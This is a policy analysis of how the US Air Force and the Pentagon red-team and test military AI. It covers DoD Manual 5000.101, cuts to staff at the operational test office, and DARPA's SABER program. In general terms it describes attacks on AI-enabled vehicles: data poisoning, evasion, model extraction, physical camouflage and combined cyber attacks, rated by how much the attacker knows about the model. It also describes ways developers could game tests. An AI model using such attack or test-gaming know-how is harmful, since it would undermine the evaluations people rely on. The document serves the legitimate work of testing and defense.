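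This supports the case for a standing red team that works on real Air Force systems and keeps inventing attacks. But it complicates Recommendation 4-4, because once testers put a threat uncovered by the red team in their test plan, it becomes a known attack that a developer can specifically prepare for. One method is adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. The committee thought this could make models more robust, but warned that if developers overdo it, an enemy with limited access might discover which attacks the model trained on.

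The trade-off also affects how the Air Force should write requirements. If a program has to improve its drone's performance against camouflage, it may make the drone worse at finding ordinary trucks. The Air Force should therefore keep the old requirement when it adds the new one, and testers need to check both.

### From a finding to a requirement and a test

In an invented example, the Air Force requires a drone to find 90 percent of vehicles. A red team puts one type of marking on 40 trucks, and the drone finds only 12 of them, or 30 percent. A drone that really found 90 percent would do this badly by chance less than once in a billion billion such tests. But the test does not give a failure rate for the field, because nobody knows how many enemy trucks will have such markings.

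The original requirement could conceal the problem. Suppose the drone finds 95 percent of ordinary vehicles and 30 percent of marked ones, and one vehicle in twenty is marked. The share it finds overall is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.9175.$$

The drone meets the 90 percent requirement despite missing most of the marked trucks. An enemy who learns about this weakness can mark all its trucks.

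The users, the testers and the red team therefore agree on a second requirement, that the drone must find 80 percent of vehicles under countermeasures. The figure is a judgment. The users might settle on 80 because analysts without the software do about as well, or because requiring more would reduce performance on ordinary vehicles too much. They also have to define "countermeasures", perhaps as anything a crew could apply to a truck in an hour with materials at hand, and specify the distances and light conditions.

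Both requirements need a limit on false alarms. Otherwise, a drone that reported every rock as a vehicle would meet them. The right limit depends on the mission. The committee noted that a system for choosing targets may need to avoid false alarms even if it misses more vehicles, while a surveillance system may need to do the opposite.

Next, the testers decide how many trials to put in the test plan. They want 95 percent confidence, which means that a drone that falls short of 80 percent should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If the drone finds exactly 80 percent, its chance of getting through 14 trials without a miss is $0.8^{14} = 0.044$, which is low enough. With 13 trials it would be 0.055, slightly too high. If the testers want to allow one miss, they need 22 trials:

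$$0.8^{22} + 22 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{21} = 0.048.$$

These are the smallest sufficient tests, and good systems would often fail them. A drone that finds 90 percent of vehicles under countermeasures easily satisfies the requirement, but it would fail the 14-trial test more than three times in four.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the drone finds 80% | If it finds 90% | If it finds 95% |
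|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 34% | 70% |
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | 88% | Over 99% |

So a program with a good drone has a reason to pay for the longer test. The testers have to choose the length in advance. If they planned 14 trials but extended the test to 22 after one miss, a drone that finds 80 percent would have a 7 percent chance of passing.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and represent the whole range of conditions in the requirement. Fourteen flights over the same marked truck in one afternoon would provide little more evidence than one flight.

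The developer will retrain the drone before the retest. If the testers then reuse the original markings, the drone may pass because it has learned them, and Finding 5-2 suggests that this wouldn't help much against new ones. So the red team might prepare 30 different countermeasures, give the developer eight to train on, and keep the other 22 for the retest, using one in each trial. This would also let the team be both integral and independent in practice, since it would help the developer without revealing the countermeasures used in the retest.

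The testers also repeat the test with ordinary vehicles. To show 90 percent at the same confidence, they would need at least 29 trials without a miss.

If the drone passes, the Air Force knows that the drone can handle the kinds of countermeasures this red team thought of, but an enemy may think of others. If the developer sees the 22 countermeasures after the test, the red team will have to make new ones for the next update.

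### What the Air Force has done since 2023

There is no public sign that the Air Force has set up the red team or appointed the test champion. A team might exist in secret or under another name, but there is no publicly known case of its findings changing a requirement or a test.

When the National Academies report came out, the Pentagon's AI office already had a red-teaming handbook and offered red-team assessments that the Air Force could use. But in 2025, retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the Air Force "is not well postured yet" for testing AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

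The Air Force has made some related changes. In an interview for FedTech's *Air Force CDAO* (2025), Susan Davenport, its chief data and AI officer, described plans for an AI center of excellence, a policy directive and a manual on managing AI risks, but did not mention red teams. The June 2025 test policy directs testers to help make requirements "clear, measurable, and testable", which is close to what the committee wanted, although the policy does not specifically cover AI or red teams. The Air Force Test Pilot School held a two-week AI workshop in August 2025 (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025, *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*), a small step toward the much greater AI training for testers that the committee had asked for.

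Parts of the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in April 2026, agree with the committee's advice. The strategy calls for continuous testing and for systems that are resilient against "novel, AI-specific threats". An Air Force spokesperson told GovCIO Media & Research, for *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, that an isolated environment would let the service check vendors without exposing its operational networks. A red team might also be able to use that environment.

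But the strategy includes neither an AI red team nor a test champion, and its main concern is speed. Testers are to work "at the speed of war" and gather enough evidence for a quick decision on fielding. The board that oversees data and AI is to shift from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". The service will challenge any older requirement that isn't in law and doesn't directly help its forces, and it can take obstacles to a Pentagon board that can waive such requirements. A rule that every important AI system must face a red team could also be challenged and waived unless Congress put it into law.

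Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon had to remove many of the old barriers, but argue that it has not expanded its ability to evaluate AI accordingly. The Pentagon wants to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their release. In May 2026 it also increased the number of approved suppliers of these models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding evaluation staff or facilities to match.

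Such deadlines strengthen the argument for a standing team. If a program starts recruiting a red team only when a new model arrives, the 30 days could easily pass before the team attempts its first attack. A team that already had people, access and a stock of unused countermeasures could start on the first day, though 30 days might still be too short to fix a serious weakness and retest the model.

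## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI systems since 2024

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued on December 9 by the Pentagon's operational test office, sets rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in all the military services. It covers operational testing and "live fire" testing, in which testers attack a system to learn whether it would survive in combat. The manual makes mandatory much of what the National Academies committee could only recommend to the Air Force. Testers must have access to the training data, keep some test data from the developer, and attack the AI. But the manual does not use the term "red team."

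### A say in the contract

The testers belong to a working group that must include experts in AI. The manual requires this group to "inform program requirements, requests for proposals, and acquisition contracts". (A request for proposals invites companies to bid.) The group also helps choose the measures of a model's performance. In the example of the Air Force drone, a tester who suspects that markings could hide a truck can therefore ask for a requirement on camouflage before any company has bid. The program doesn't have to agree, because the group's duty to inform the requirements doesn't let it dictate them.

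The manual does not tie this role to JCIDS, so the role should continue after that process ends. DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, records in its *Policies and Guides Change Log* that the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS on January 15, 2026.

The rules on access are firmer. The program manager must ensure that the test organizations can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. The test organizations also advise the manager on contract terms that would give them the trained model's internal settings, details of its training and access to the developer's computing environment. All of this depends on what the contract gives the government. The rules give the access to the test organizations, so a red team would have to get it through them.

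### Keeping test data from the developer

The Department of Defense manual divides a program's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | To check how well the model is learning, and adjust the training | Yes |
| Test | To assess the trained model | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | To judge how the model would perform in operations | No |

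The independent set is held-out test data that may not share any items with the other sets and must include examples unlike those the model trained on. The manual also calls for the set to grow over time, and for the program to describe that growth in its requirements and test planning. A red team could be very useful here, because the testers could add each countermeasure the team invents to the set.

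The ban on shared items still allows near-duplicates. Two video frames taken half a second apart are different images, but they show the same truck from almost the same angle. If one is in the training data and the other is in the independent set, the drone may pass partly because it was trained on a nearly identical image. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping whole flights or locations out of the training data.

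Repeated attempts are another problem. The manual allows a program to repeat the training until the model reaches the required performance. This is harmless as long as the program uses the data meant for tuning, but not if every new version also takes the independent test. In the 100-trial test worked out for the drone, a model that found only 80 percent of vehicles had a 4.7 percent chance of passing. Suppose the developer submits ten versions, none of them any better than that, and each faces 100 fresh trials. The chance that at least one passes is

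$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} = 0.38.$$

The manual sets no limit on the number of attempts. A test plan could set one, or require a better result at each retest.

The test organizations must keep the held-out data from the developer, in coordination with a "trusted agent" whom the program manager sets up with them. The agent helps develop and maintain the test datasets. The manual calls this person or body the program's trusted agent, but it doesn't define the role, require the agent to work outside the program or specify who pays. The rules for cyber red teams are stricter, since their trusted agents must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they learn anything.

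Someone who can see both the held-out images and the training data has to check that no image is in both. This is a practical reason for involving the program, but the test organizations could do the check themselves because they are entitled to the training data. An agent who also answers to the program manager might innocently mention that the test includes a lot of snow, and the developer could then add snowy images to the training data without having seen any of the test. The simplest fix would be to appoint the agent from a test organization and have the agent sign a non-disclosure agreement like the one for cyber tests.

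### Attacks without a named attacker

Live fire tests of an AI system must include data poisoning, evasion, "interrogation", "extraction" and "counter-AI techniques". The manual's glossary doesn't define counter-AI techniques. It defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information, which every user does, and extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which isn't an attack. Read literally, these definitions would let a program satisfy part of the requirement by using the system normally. Testers would need to put more precise definitions in the test plan. They would also need to state the assumed skill of the attacker and the failure rate they will accept, because the manual specifies neither.

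If the rules only require testers to attack the drone's model, an engineer can run well-known evasion methods from a public software library and record the results. This test is cheap, and other testers can repeat it after every update. But the National Academies committee found that defenses designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones. The engineer has no instruction to invent new attacks and no reason to combine attacks, as an enemy might by breaking into a supplier's network to poison the drone's training images.

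The Department of Defense's AI manual does bring in a red team indirectly, by telling testers to follow the office's companion manual on survivability, which requires a certified cyber red team. But the AI manual doesn't require that team to carry out the AI attacks, or anyone to check that it could. A program might therefore have a cyber red team attack the drone's computers and separate engineers attack its model. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has been developing a specialist red team for autonomous vehicles, but the manual doesn't require programs to use one.

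Some systems may not have to face the AI attacks, because the manual lists the mandatory ones in its section on live fire testing. Testing of the model itself "may include" evaluation under adversarial attack. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a set of answers about the new rules, explains that the office keeps separate oversight lists for operational and live fire testing. Software that helps analysts sort drone video might be only on the operational list because it is unlikely to be fired on, even though an enemy would have good reason to deceive it.

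The rules give testers a fair amount of independence in choosing their targets. The test organizations write the test plan, and the operational test office must approve it if the system is on its oversight list. Testers' independence in money and access is more doubtful, because the program manager provides the infrastructure for the test data and negotiates the contract on which access depends. The test organizations report under the Pentagon's general rules for testing, and the operational test office can send its own evaluation of systems on its list to the Secretary and Congress. No publicly known attack under the manual has yet changed a requirement or a test plan.

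### The AI that the rules leave out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because the office considered this the most mature area for testing. It does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or "other advanced types of AI". It therefore covers the drone's recognition software, but not a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports or a drone that learned to maneuver by trial and error. Agent hijacking is also largely outside the rules, since most AI agents run on generative models.

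The exclusion was defensible in 2024. The scheme of four datasets works well if every image has a correct answer, but many summaries of the same report may be acceptable. Testers would also struggle to show that a held-out document was not in the training data of a model trained on much of the web. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, reinforcement learning suits situations where a model makes a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps adversarial environment. A tester can't simply mark each of those choices right or wrong, as they could with the label on a picture of a truck.

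By 2026, the manual's exclusion of generative models was much harder to defend, because US Central Command had used one in choosing targets and the Pentagon wanted to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The general rules for operational testing and for software still apply to generative models, but the rules on held-out data and AI attacks do not. Each program therefore decides for itself whether to follow those rules for the most widely used kind of AI. The manual is also inconsistent, because its instructions to testers include planning for "hallucinations", which are a fault of the generative models it excludes.

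The office promised to update the manual once methods of testing the excluded systems had matured. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual's original date and no changes. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul the Pentagon's test policies and manuals with its partners, so a revision may be coming.

Developmental testing of AI has even fewer rules. The February 2025 guidebook is only advisory, and it too leaves generative AI to later releases. Developmental testers of cyber defenses have had their own manual since February 2026, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), but the July list includes no such manual for AI.

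The guidebook does recommend one technique that could complement a red team. Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave. If a red team alters a thousand images and the drone recognizes the truck in all of them, the team has checked a thousand cases. A proof might show that no change below a certain size to a particular image could make the drone miss the truck. Such a proof covers more cases than any red team could try, but only for the kind of change it addresses. A proof about slight changes in brightness doesn't apply to a tarpaulin over the truck, which is the sort of thing a red team would think of. The guidebook therefore presents formal methods as a supplement to physical testing.

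In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked for a test harness with automated red-teaming. A harness is software that feeds test cases to a model and records what it does. If it can also generate attacks, testers can attack every new version of a model within hours, which would help with a 30-day deadline. The test's independence would depend on who operates the harness. A developer who could run all the attacks at will would soon learn to pass them, so testers would have to withhold some from the developer. They would still need people to look for kinds of attack not yet programmed into the tool.

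### The office that enforces the rules

A program on the operational test office's oversight list needs the office's approval for any exception to the AI manual, so the rules depend on an office that has been losing staff.

Congress created the office in 1983. According to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. Title 10 of the US Code sets out the office's main duties, and Congress added live fire testing in 1986. The law requires an assessment, before mass production, of whether a weapon is ready for combat, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A Secretary can't repeal these duties but can decide how many people are available to carry them out.

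On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to reorganize. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying systems quickly, and that Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and the order left it with 30.

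The appendix to GAO's June 2026 report has different starting figures. The authorized civilian positions in its table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program, which supports the cyber red teams, recovered more fully than the office as a whole, going from 10 positions to five and then to nine.

The number of programs on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, the number of programs per civilian position rose from two or three, depending on the starting number of positions, to nearly six. With 45 positions and the same list, it would be just under four. Not every removal was due to the cuts. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and that the office decided others no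 longer needed oversight.

GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual programs told the auditors that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and it lost some of its secure space for classified work. The staff thought these changes made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. As Scanlon notes, GAO reported this as a risk and did not confirm a case in which it had happened.

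The critics argue partly that the cuts weakened the office's independence. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the order eliminated senior civilians whose rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. A junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also wrote that the Pentagon had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts. They cited a provision in the fiscal 2026 defense act that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross are Democrats and political opponents of Hegseth, but most of the letter's figures on the effects of the cuts come from GAO.

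The "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the traditional steps, is a particular concern for AI. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the oversight list, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand oversight of them. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live fire tests. DOT&E has said that it may keep AI-enabled programs on the list until the new way of testing them is proven. That would be a sensible priority, but it would help only programs already on the list.

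The office has also become less open. On July 30, 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO found on August 17 that the files were still online for anyone who knew the addresses. It has published its own copies and argues that the removal appears to violate federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report to Congress.

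Congress might reverse some of these changes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill not yet law in early December, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

For now, DOT&E still has its legal powers and uses them. In fiscal 2025, it approved 87 test plans and 28 master plans or test strategies, often with conditions. It rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programs lacked the resources to check that their simulations were realistic. The office says it has remained objective and independent. The rejections are some evidence for this, but the approval figures don't measure how closely its smaller staff read the plans.

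### Merging the tests

The office also wants to change the sequence of tests. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E called for "more extreme measures to greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Operational testers would help program managers write testable requirements early and use data from the whole life of a system, including the contractor's own tests.

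One argument for this is that finding problems late is expensive. GAO wants testers involved from the acquisition strategy onward for the same reason. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of the 13, according to Senator Warren's office.

Early integration suits AI especially well because developers retrain models repeatedly, so a single operational test at the end would often examine a version about to be replaced. Sharing data would also help with a shortage of evidence. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports in fiscal 2025, DOT&E had too little data from early testing and fielding to judge at least one of a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

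The objection is that testers who help write a requirement and advise on the design may later be reluctant to report that the system doesn't work. The Defense Science Board saw the same danger of capture in red teams that worked too closely with a program. Operational testers have also been useful because they often disagree with a program about whether its system is ready. In fiscal 2025, the office could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four fully effective. Supporters of integration can cite the same figure, since earlier operational testing might have exposed the other seven systems' problems while they were cheap to fix.

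Reliance on the contractor's data creates a more specific problem. Suppose the drone really finds 80 percent of vehicles, and the contractor tests it on five flights with 20 vehicles each. On any one flight, it has a 21 percent chance of finding at least 18 of the 20. The chance that this happens on at least one of the five is

$$1-(1-0.206)^5 = 0.68.$$

A contractor who handed over only the best flight would therefore have about a two in three chance of showing a detection rate of 90 percent or more. This could happen without any falsification, since the contractor might sincerely believe that bad weather or a faulty camera had affected the other flights. Testers who want to use such data need a record of every flight, including the failures, and should agree beforehand on the reasons for excluding one.

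The two sides disagree more about sharing decisions than about sharing data. Operational testers can attend the design meetings and reuse the contractor's recordings without giving the program any control over the held-out data, the choice of attacks or the final report. The AI manual already tells testers to use all relevant data, including the contractor's, but requires them to keep an independent test set.

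This arrangement needs more people than a single test at the end, because somebody has to follow the program for years and somebody else should judge the result. An office with nearly four programs for each civilian position will find that difficult and may end up relying on the contractor's tests because it has no time to arrange its own.

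## DARPA's red team for autonomous ground and air vehicles

The Pentagon's AI manual requires testers to attack some AI systems but doesn't explain how an enemy would do this in the field. DARPA started a program in 2025 to find out. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a plan to build an AI red team that serves as a model for others, have it attack autonomous vehicles in realistic conditions, and pass on its tools and methods to other testers.

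### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate an AI system if they control its input. They have since demonstrated data poisoning, evasion and model extraction, but usually in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. According to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for the program, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in practice in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

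In a typical laboratory study, the researcher chooses the exact image that the model receives. If the study produces a pattern that makes the model misread any object carrying it, that pattern still has to work outdoors in glare and rain, from changing distances and angles, and after the vehicle's software has processed the picture. An enemy also has to learn enough about the model to design the pattern, and then place it where the vehicle will pass.

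DARPA told bidders that the earlier research gives a "large upper bound" on how effective attacks could be. This is plausible for a single attack, since field conditions only add obstacles, but less so for several attacks combined. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer, said researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm. The risk in the field could therefore be lower or higher than the laboratory results suggest. The National Academies committee had doubted that many laboratory attacks would be practical against fielded systems, and SABER could test that experimentally.

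### Four kinds of attack in one team

SABER's red team can use four kinds of technique. Physical attacks change the scene in front of the sensors. Adversarial AI uses knowledge of models' weaknesses to work out which changes will mislead them. Cyber attacks break into the computers that hold the data or the model, and electronic warfare interferes with sensors and signals. The team can combine these, for example by stealing a copy of the model and using it to design a better physical disguise.

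In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for bidders, Bastian (2025) marked eight places to attack a drone's AI, from the landscape where the developer collects training images, through the sensors and the database, to the finished model. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) made the same complaint about red teams for generative AI, saying these teams overlook how models interact with users and their surroundings.

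Combining cyber and machine-learning specialists also fills gaps in each group's expertise. Cyber red teams often know little about attacking machine learning. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led red teams for AI companies, notes that machine-learning specialists may lack the tradecraft of a foreign intelligence service.

SABER covers only attacks that work through the AI. The team can break into a vehicle's computer to alter its model, but not to take over the steering directly. This keeps the team from spending time on flaws that an ordinary cyber red team would find. It also means SABER can't establish how easy the vehicle is to stop, since an enemy may be able to stop it with a ditch or an ordinary jammer, without fooling the AI.

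### The vehicles and the exercises

DARPA planned two exercises, each with a different vehicle:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | Rotary-wing drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Planned site | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
| Expected sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Optical camera, possibly a thermal one |
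| The red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

The ground vehicle has more kinds of sensors, so an attack that fools one may fail because the others still work. But it follows fairly predictable paths, which makes it easier to decide where to put something in its way. The drone depends on fewer sensors but can approach from any direction. Bastian chose such different vehicles hoping that attacks that worked on both would also apply to new systems.

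Average speed is convenient to measure, but users care about other things too. An attack that makes the vehicle overlook a soldier might not slow it down, so the test plan for a real vehicle would need a separate measure of safety.

DARPA has not publicly named the ground vehicle. One bidder assumed it would come from RACER, DARPA's program for fast off-road driving, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this when it answered. If the bidder was right, the red team came late. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA declared RACER ready to move to military units and commercial users on January 14, 2026. An Army engineer brigade had already used a RACER vehicle in a mine-clearing demonstration in late 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA RACER Program Nears End After Army Autonomy Tests*. Bastian had told SIGNAL Media that the Army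 needed to red-team such vehicles thoroughly before deploying them at full scale.

The program lasts 24 months, and the first four are for preparation. Each exercise then takes nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The last two months of the program are for writing up the methods and lessons.

Each exercise also includes a working system for retraining the model, so the team can try data poisoning. When a bidder asked whether the vehicle's developers were certain to train on the poisoned data, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that there were no guarantees. This is more realistic than training the model directly on the poisoned data, because a real attacker has no guarantee either. But if the developers don't train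 on the data, the team should still find out what effect it would have had, since a later attacker may succeed in getting poisoned data into training.

### Measuring the red team

The program's hypothesis is that an AI red team with the latest techniques of all four kinds can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. In the first experiment of each exercise, the team uses only existing tools. It then adds the new ones, and DARPA expects its score to exceed the starting level by 10 percent in the third month, 20 percent in the sixth, and 40 percent in the ninth.

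The score, called AI Red Team Effectiveness, is

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between zero and one. The weights $\theta$ add up to one, and DARPA can change them between exercises.

In an invented example with equal weights, the first attack slows the ground vehicle to 80 percent of its normal speed, and time and cost are both 0.6. The weighted average is 0.67, which gives a score of 1.5. The team then halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further. The score rises 43 percent to 2.14, which meets the team's final target. With time and cost unchanged, the team would have had to slow the vehicle to about 23 percent of its normal speed to reach the same target.

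Counting time and cost makes sense, because more enemies can afford a cheap attack. But somebody writing a requirement for the vehicle needs to see $P$ separately. The score is also supposed to rise even if the vehicle doesn't change, so it mainly measures the red team.

Bastian's slides define $P$ for the drone as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the success rate without an attack. Taken literally, this would lower the team's score when its attacks worked better. The definition in the call for proposals does not have this problem.

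Comparing a team's later scores with its first one is also a weak test of the hypothesis. By the ninth month, the team will have had three earlier chances to study the vehicle, and it might have improved even with its old tools. The vehicle may also change, because its developers may act on the red team's feedback. Making the vehicle more robust is outside SABER's scope, but DARPA said the red team would certainly share feedback with them. A second team with the same practice but only the existing tools would allow a fairer comparison. If that is too expensive, DARPA could at least keep a copy of the original vehicle software and have the red team attack it again at the end.

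### How much the team knows about its target

DARPA told bidders that it would vary the red team's access to the target across four levels. Researchers widely use the terms for the first three. DARPA did not define the fourth, "hidden-box", but probably means that the team cannot even query the model.

| Level | What the team has | A comparable enemy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internal settings and design | One who has stolen the model or recruited an insider |
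| Gray-box | Some of this information, such as the type of model | One who has obtained documents from a supplier |
| Black-box | The ability to give the model inputs and see its outputs | One who has captured a working vehicle but can't read its software |
| Hidden-box | Only what it can learn from outside | One who watches the vehicle from a distance |

The call for proposals seems stricter, because it ruled out handing over passwords or model settings before an attack. DARPA may have relaxed this rule for some experiments, or the team may have to break in to get white-box access.

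A red team can measure how much extra knowledge matters by trying the same attack with and without it. Varying access in this way could help settle the dispute in GAO's review of cyber tests over whether testers had been told too much.

Suppose that an attack stops the ground vehicle in 70 percent of runs when the team has the model's settings, and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If $q$ is the chance that an enemy has obtained the settings, the attack's overall chance of success is

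$$0.70q+0.20(1-q)=0.20+0.50q.$$

This is 25 percent if $q$ is 0.1 and 45 percent if $q$ is 0.5, so protecting the model is clearly worthwhile. If the two success rates had been 70 and 65 percent, secrecy would hardly help, and the developers would have to make the vehicle itself more robust.

A week on a test range can give estimates of the 70 and the 20, but not of $q$, which depends on what a foreign intelligence service can do in several years. $q$ also changes over time, because an army that uses drones in battle will lose some, and an enemy who examines the wreckage may move from hidden-box to white-box access. Basing a requirement on the hidden-box result alone would be unwise for a vehicle meant to serve for ten years.

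When a red team with almost no information succeeds, this is strong evidence of a practical danger, because many enemies could do the same. When that team fails, it may only have run out of time. A failure by a team with full access is more reassuring, though it is evidence only about the attacks that team tried.

The red team should make its hidden-box attacks before any member studies the model's settings, or a separate group should make them. DARPA wants full sharing within the team, so once one member has studied the settings, the team's later attacks are no longer hidden-box. DARPA also said it might provide a practice stand-in for the target vehicle, and a close copy would give the team information that an enemy might not have.

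If DARPA gives the red team the model's settings, the team saves the time and money an enemy would have spent stealing them. The scores will then understate the time and money a white-box attack takes, unless DARPA adds an estimate for the theft.

Finally, the test needs enough runs. If an attack succeeds in 14 of 20 runs with full access and 8 of 20 with none, a gap at least that large favoring full access would occur about one time in 18 even if access made no difference. DARPA also plans to vary the operating conditions, so a week of driving may leave only a few runs for each combination of access level and conditions.

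### Who runs the team, and who sells military AI

DARPA forms the red team from contractors it selects and a government team, which can include national laboratories and university research centers. The contractors develop the attack tools and help at the exercises. The government team leads in planning and carrying out the attacks.

Existing DARPA and other government research projects supply the vehicles, so the vehicles' developers don't choose the attacks. However, DARPA may be paying for both a vehicle and the team that attacks it. This arrangement is less independent than one in which an outside body could pick any vehicle the Army was about to buy.

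DARPA's funding frees the red team from any one acquisition program, at least until SABER ends. At least one contract pays the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, so the company's fee doesn't depend on whether its attacks work. Poor results could still hurt a contractor's chances of getting more work.

The government team controls access during the exercises and also evaluates them, although it is part of the red team whose effectiveness is being scored. People usually worry that red teams will go easy on a program. Here, the 40 percent target also creates an incentive to start with a weak baseline or count doubtful successes. An evaluator who took no part in the attacks could reduce both risks.

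The government team compiles the lessons for use by other organizations, including the operational test office, Cyber Command and the Army office that provides simulated threats for testing. All of them are outside the projects that built the vehicles but within the Defense Department. Contractors need DARPA's permission to publish anything about the program, and DARPA has not promised a public report.

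Companies that sell military AI take part in SABER. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, two of the known contractors, are large arms manufacturers with their own autonomous systems. A third, the software company Kitware, has a partner that works on autonomy. DARPA prohibits a company from advising it under a support contract while working on SABER, unless the agency's deputy director grants a waiver. This stops a company from helping to manage a program that pays it, but the call for proposals has no specific rule for companies that make the kind of system the red team attacks.

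Excluding every company that builds these vehicles or has ties to their developers would exclude many of the people who understand them. But a contractor might test its own product or a partner's less aggressively, and could learn a competitor's weaknesses by attacking its vehicle. It might also sell a defense against an attack it helped develop. General federal procurement rules cover conflicts of interest, and DARPA may have dealt with these cases in contracts that are not public. A sensible minimum would be for each contractor to declare its ties to the vehicles' developers, and for the government team to choose which attacks to try on a vehicle when a contractor has such ties.

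### Awards and missing results

DARPA expected work to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts began on February 1, 2026. HigherGov's contract database entry *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists Lockheed Martin's contract as worth up to $4.7 million over two years, with 51 bids in the competition. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Its announcement also mentions techniques for defending against attacks, although DARPA had told bidders that it was not interested in defense.

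If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the ground exercise started in June 2026 and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. DARPA does not appear to have published results or confirmed that these experiments happened. SABER is not publicly known to have changed a requirement or a test plan.

People who write test plans would benefit most from a comparison of the same attacks in the laboratory and in the field. If the attacks rank in roughly the same order of severity in both settings, a program could try hundreds of attacks cheaply in the laboratory and take only the worst ones to the test range. Otherwise, it will need to budget for many more field trials.

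The first experiment may be as important as the last. If existing tools already slow the vehicle badly, the Pentagon has a good reason to require every similar program to try those tools now, without waiting for a specialist team. If only the new combinations work, a program will need to book such a team well in advance. Bastian's briefing listed another obstacle to using specialist teams: no Pentagon organization had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, as the NSA does for cyber teams. SABER's vehicles could be used to test new teams by having them look for weaknesses that the examiners already know about.

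Requirements writers would need to know how much performance a vehicle loses at each level of enemy access, and the number of runs. They could then require the ground vehicle to keep, say, 80 percent of its normal speed against an enemy who can only watch it, and 50 percent against one who has stolen the model. They would also want to know whether the vehicle's supervisor noticed the attack, since a supervisor who notices can take over or call the vehicle back.

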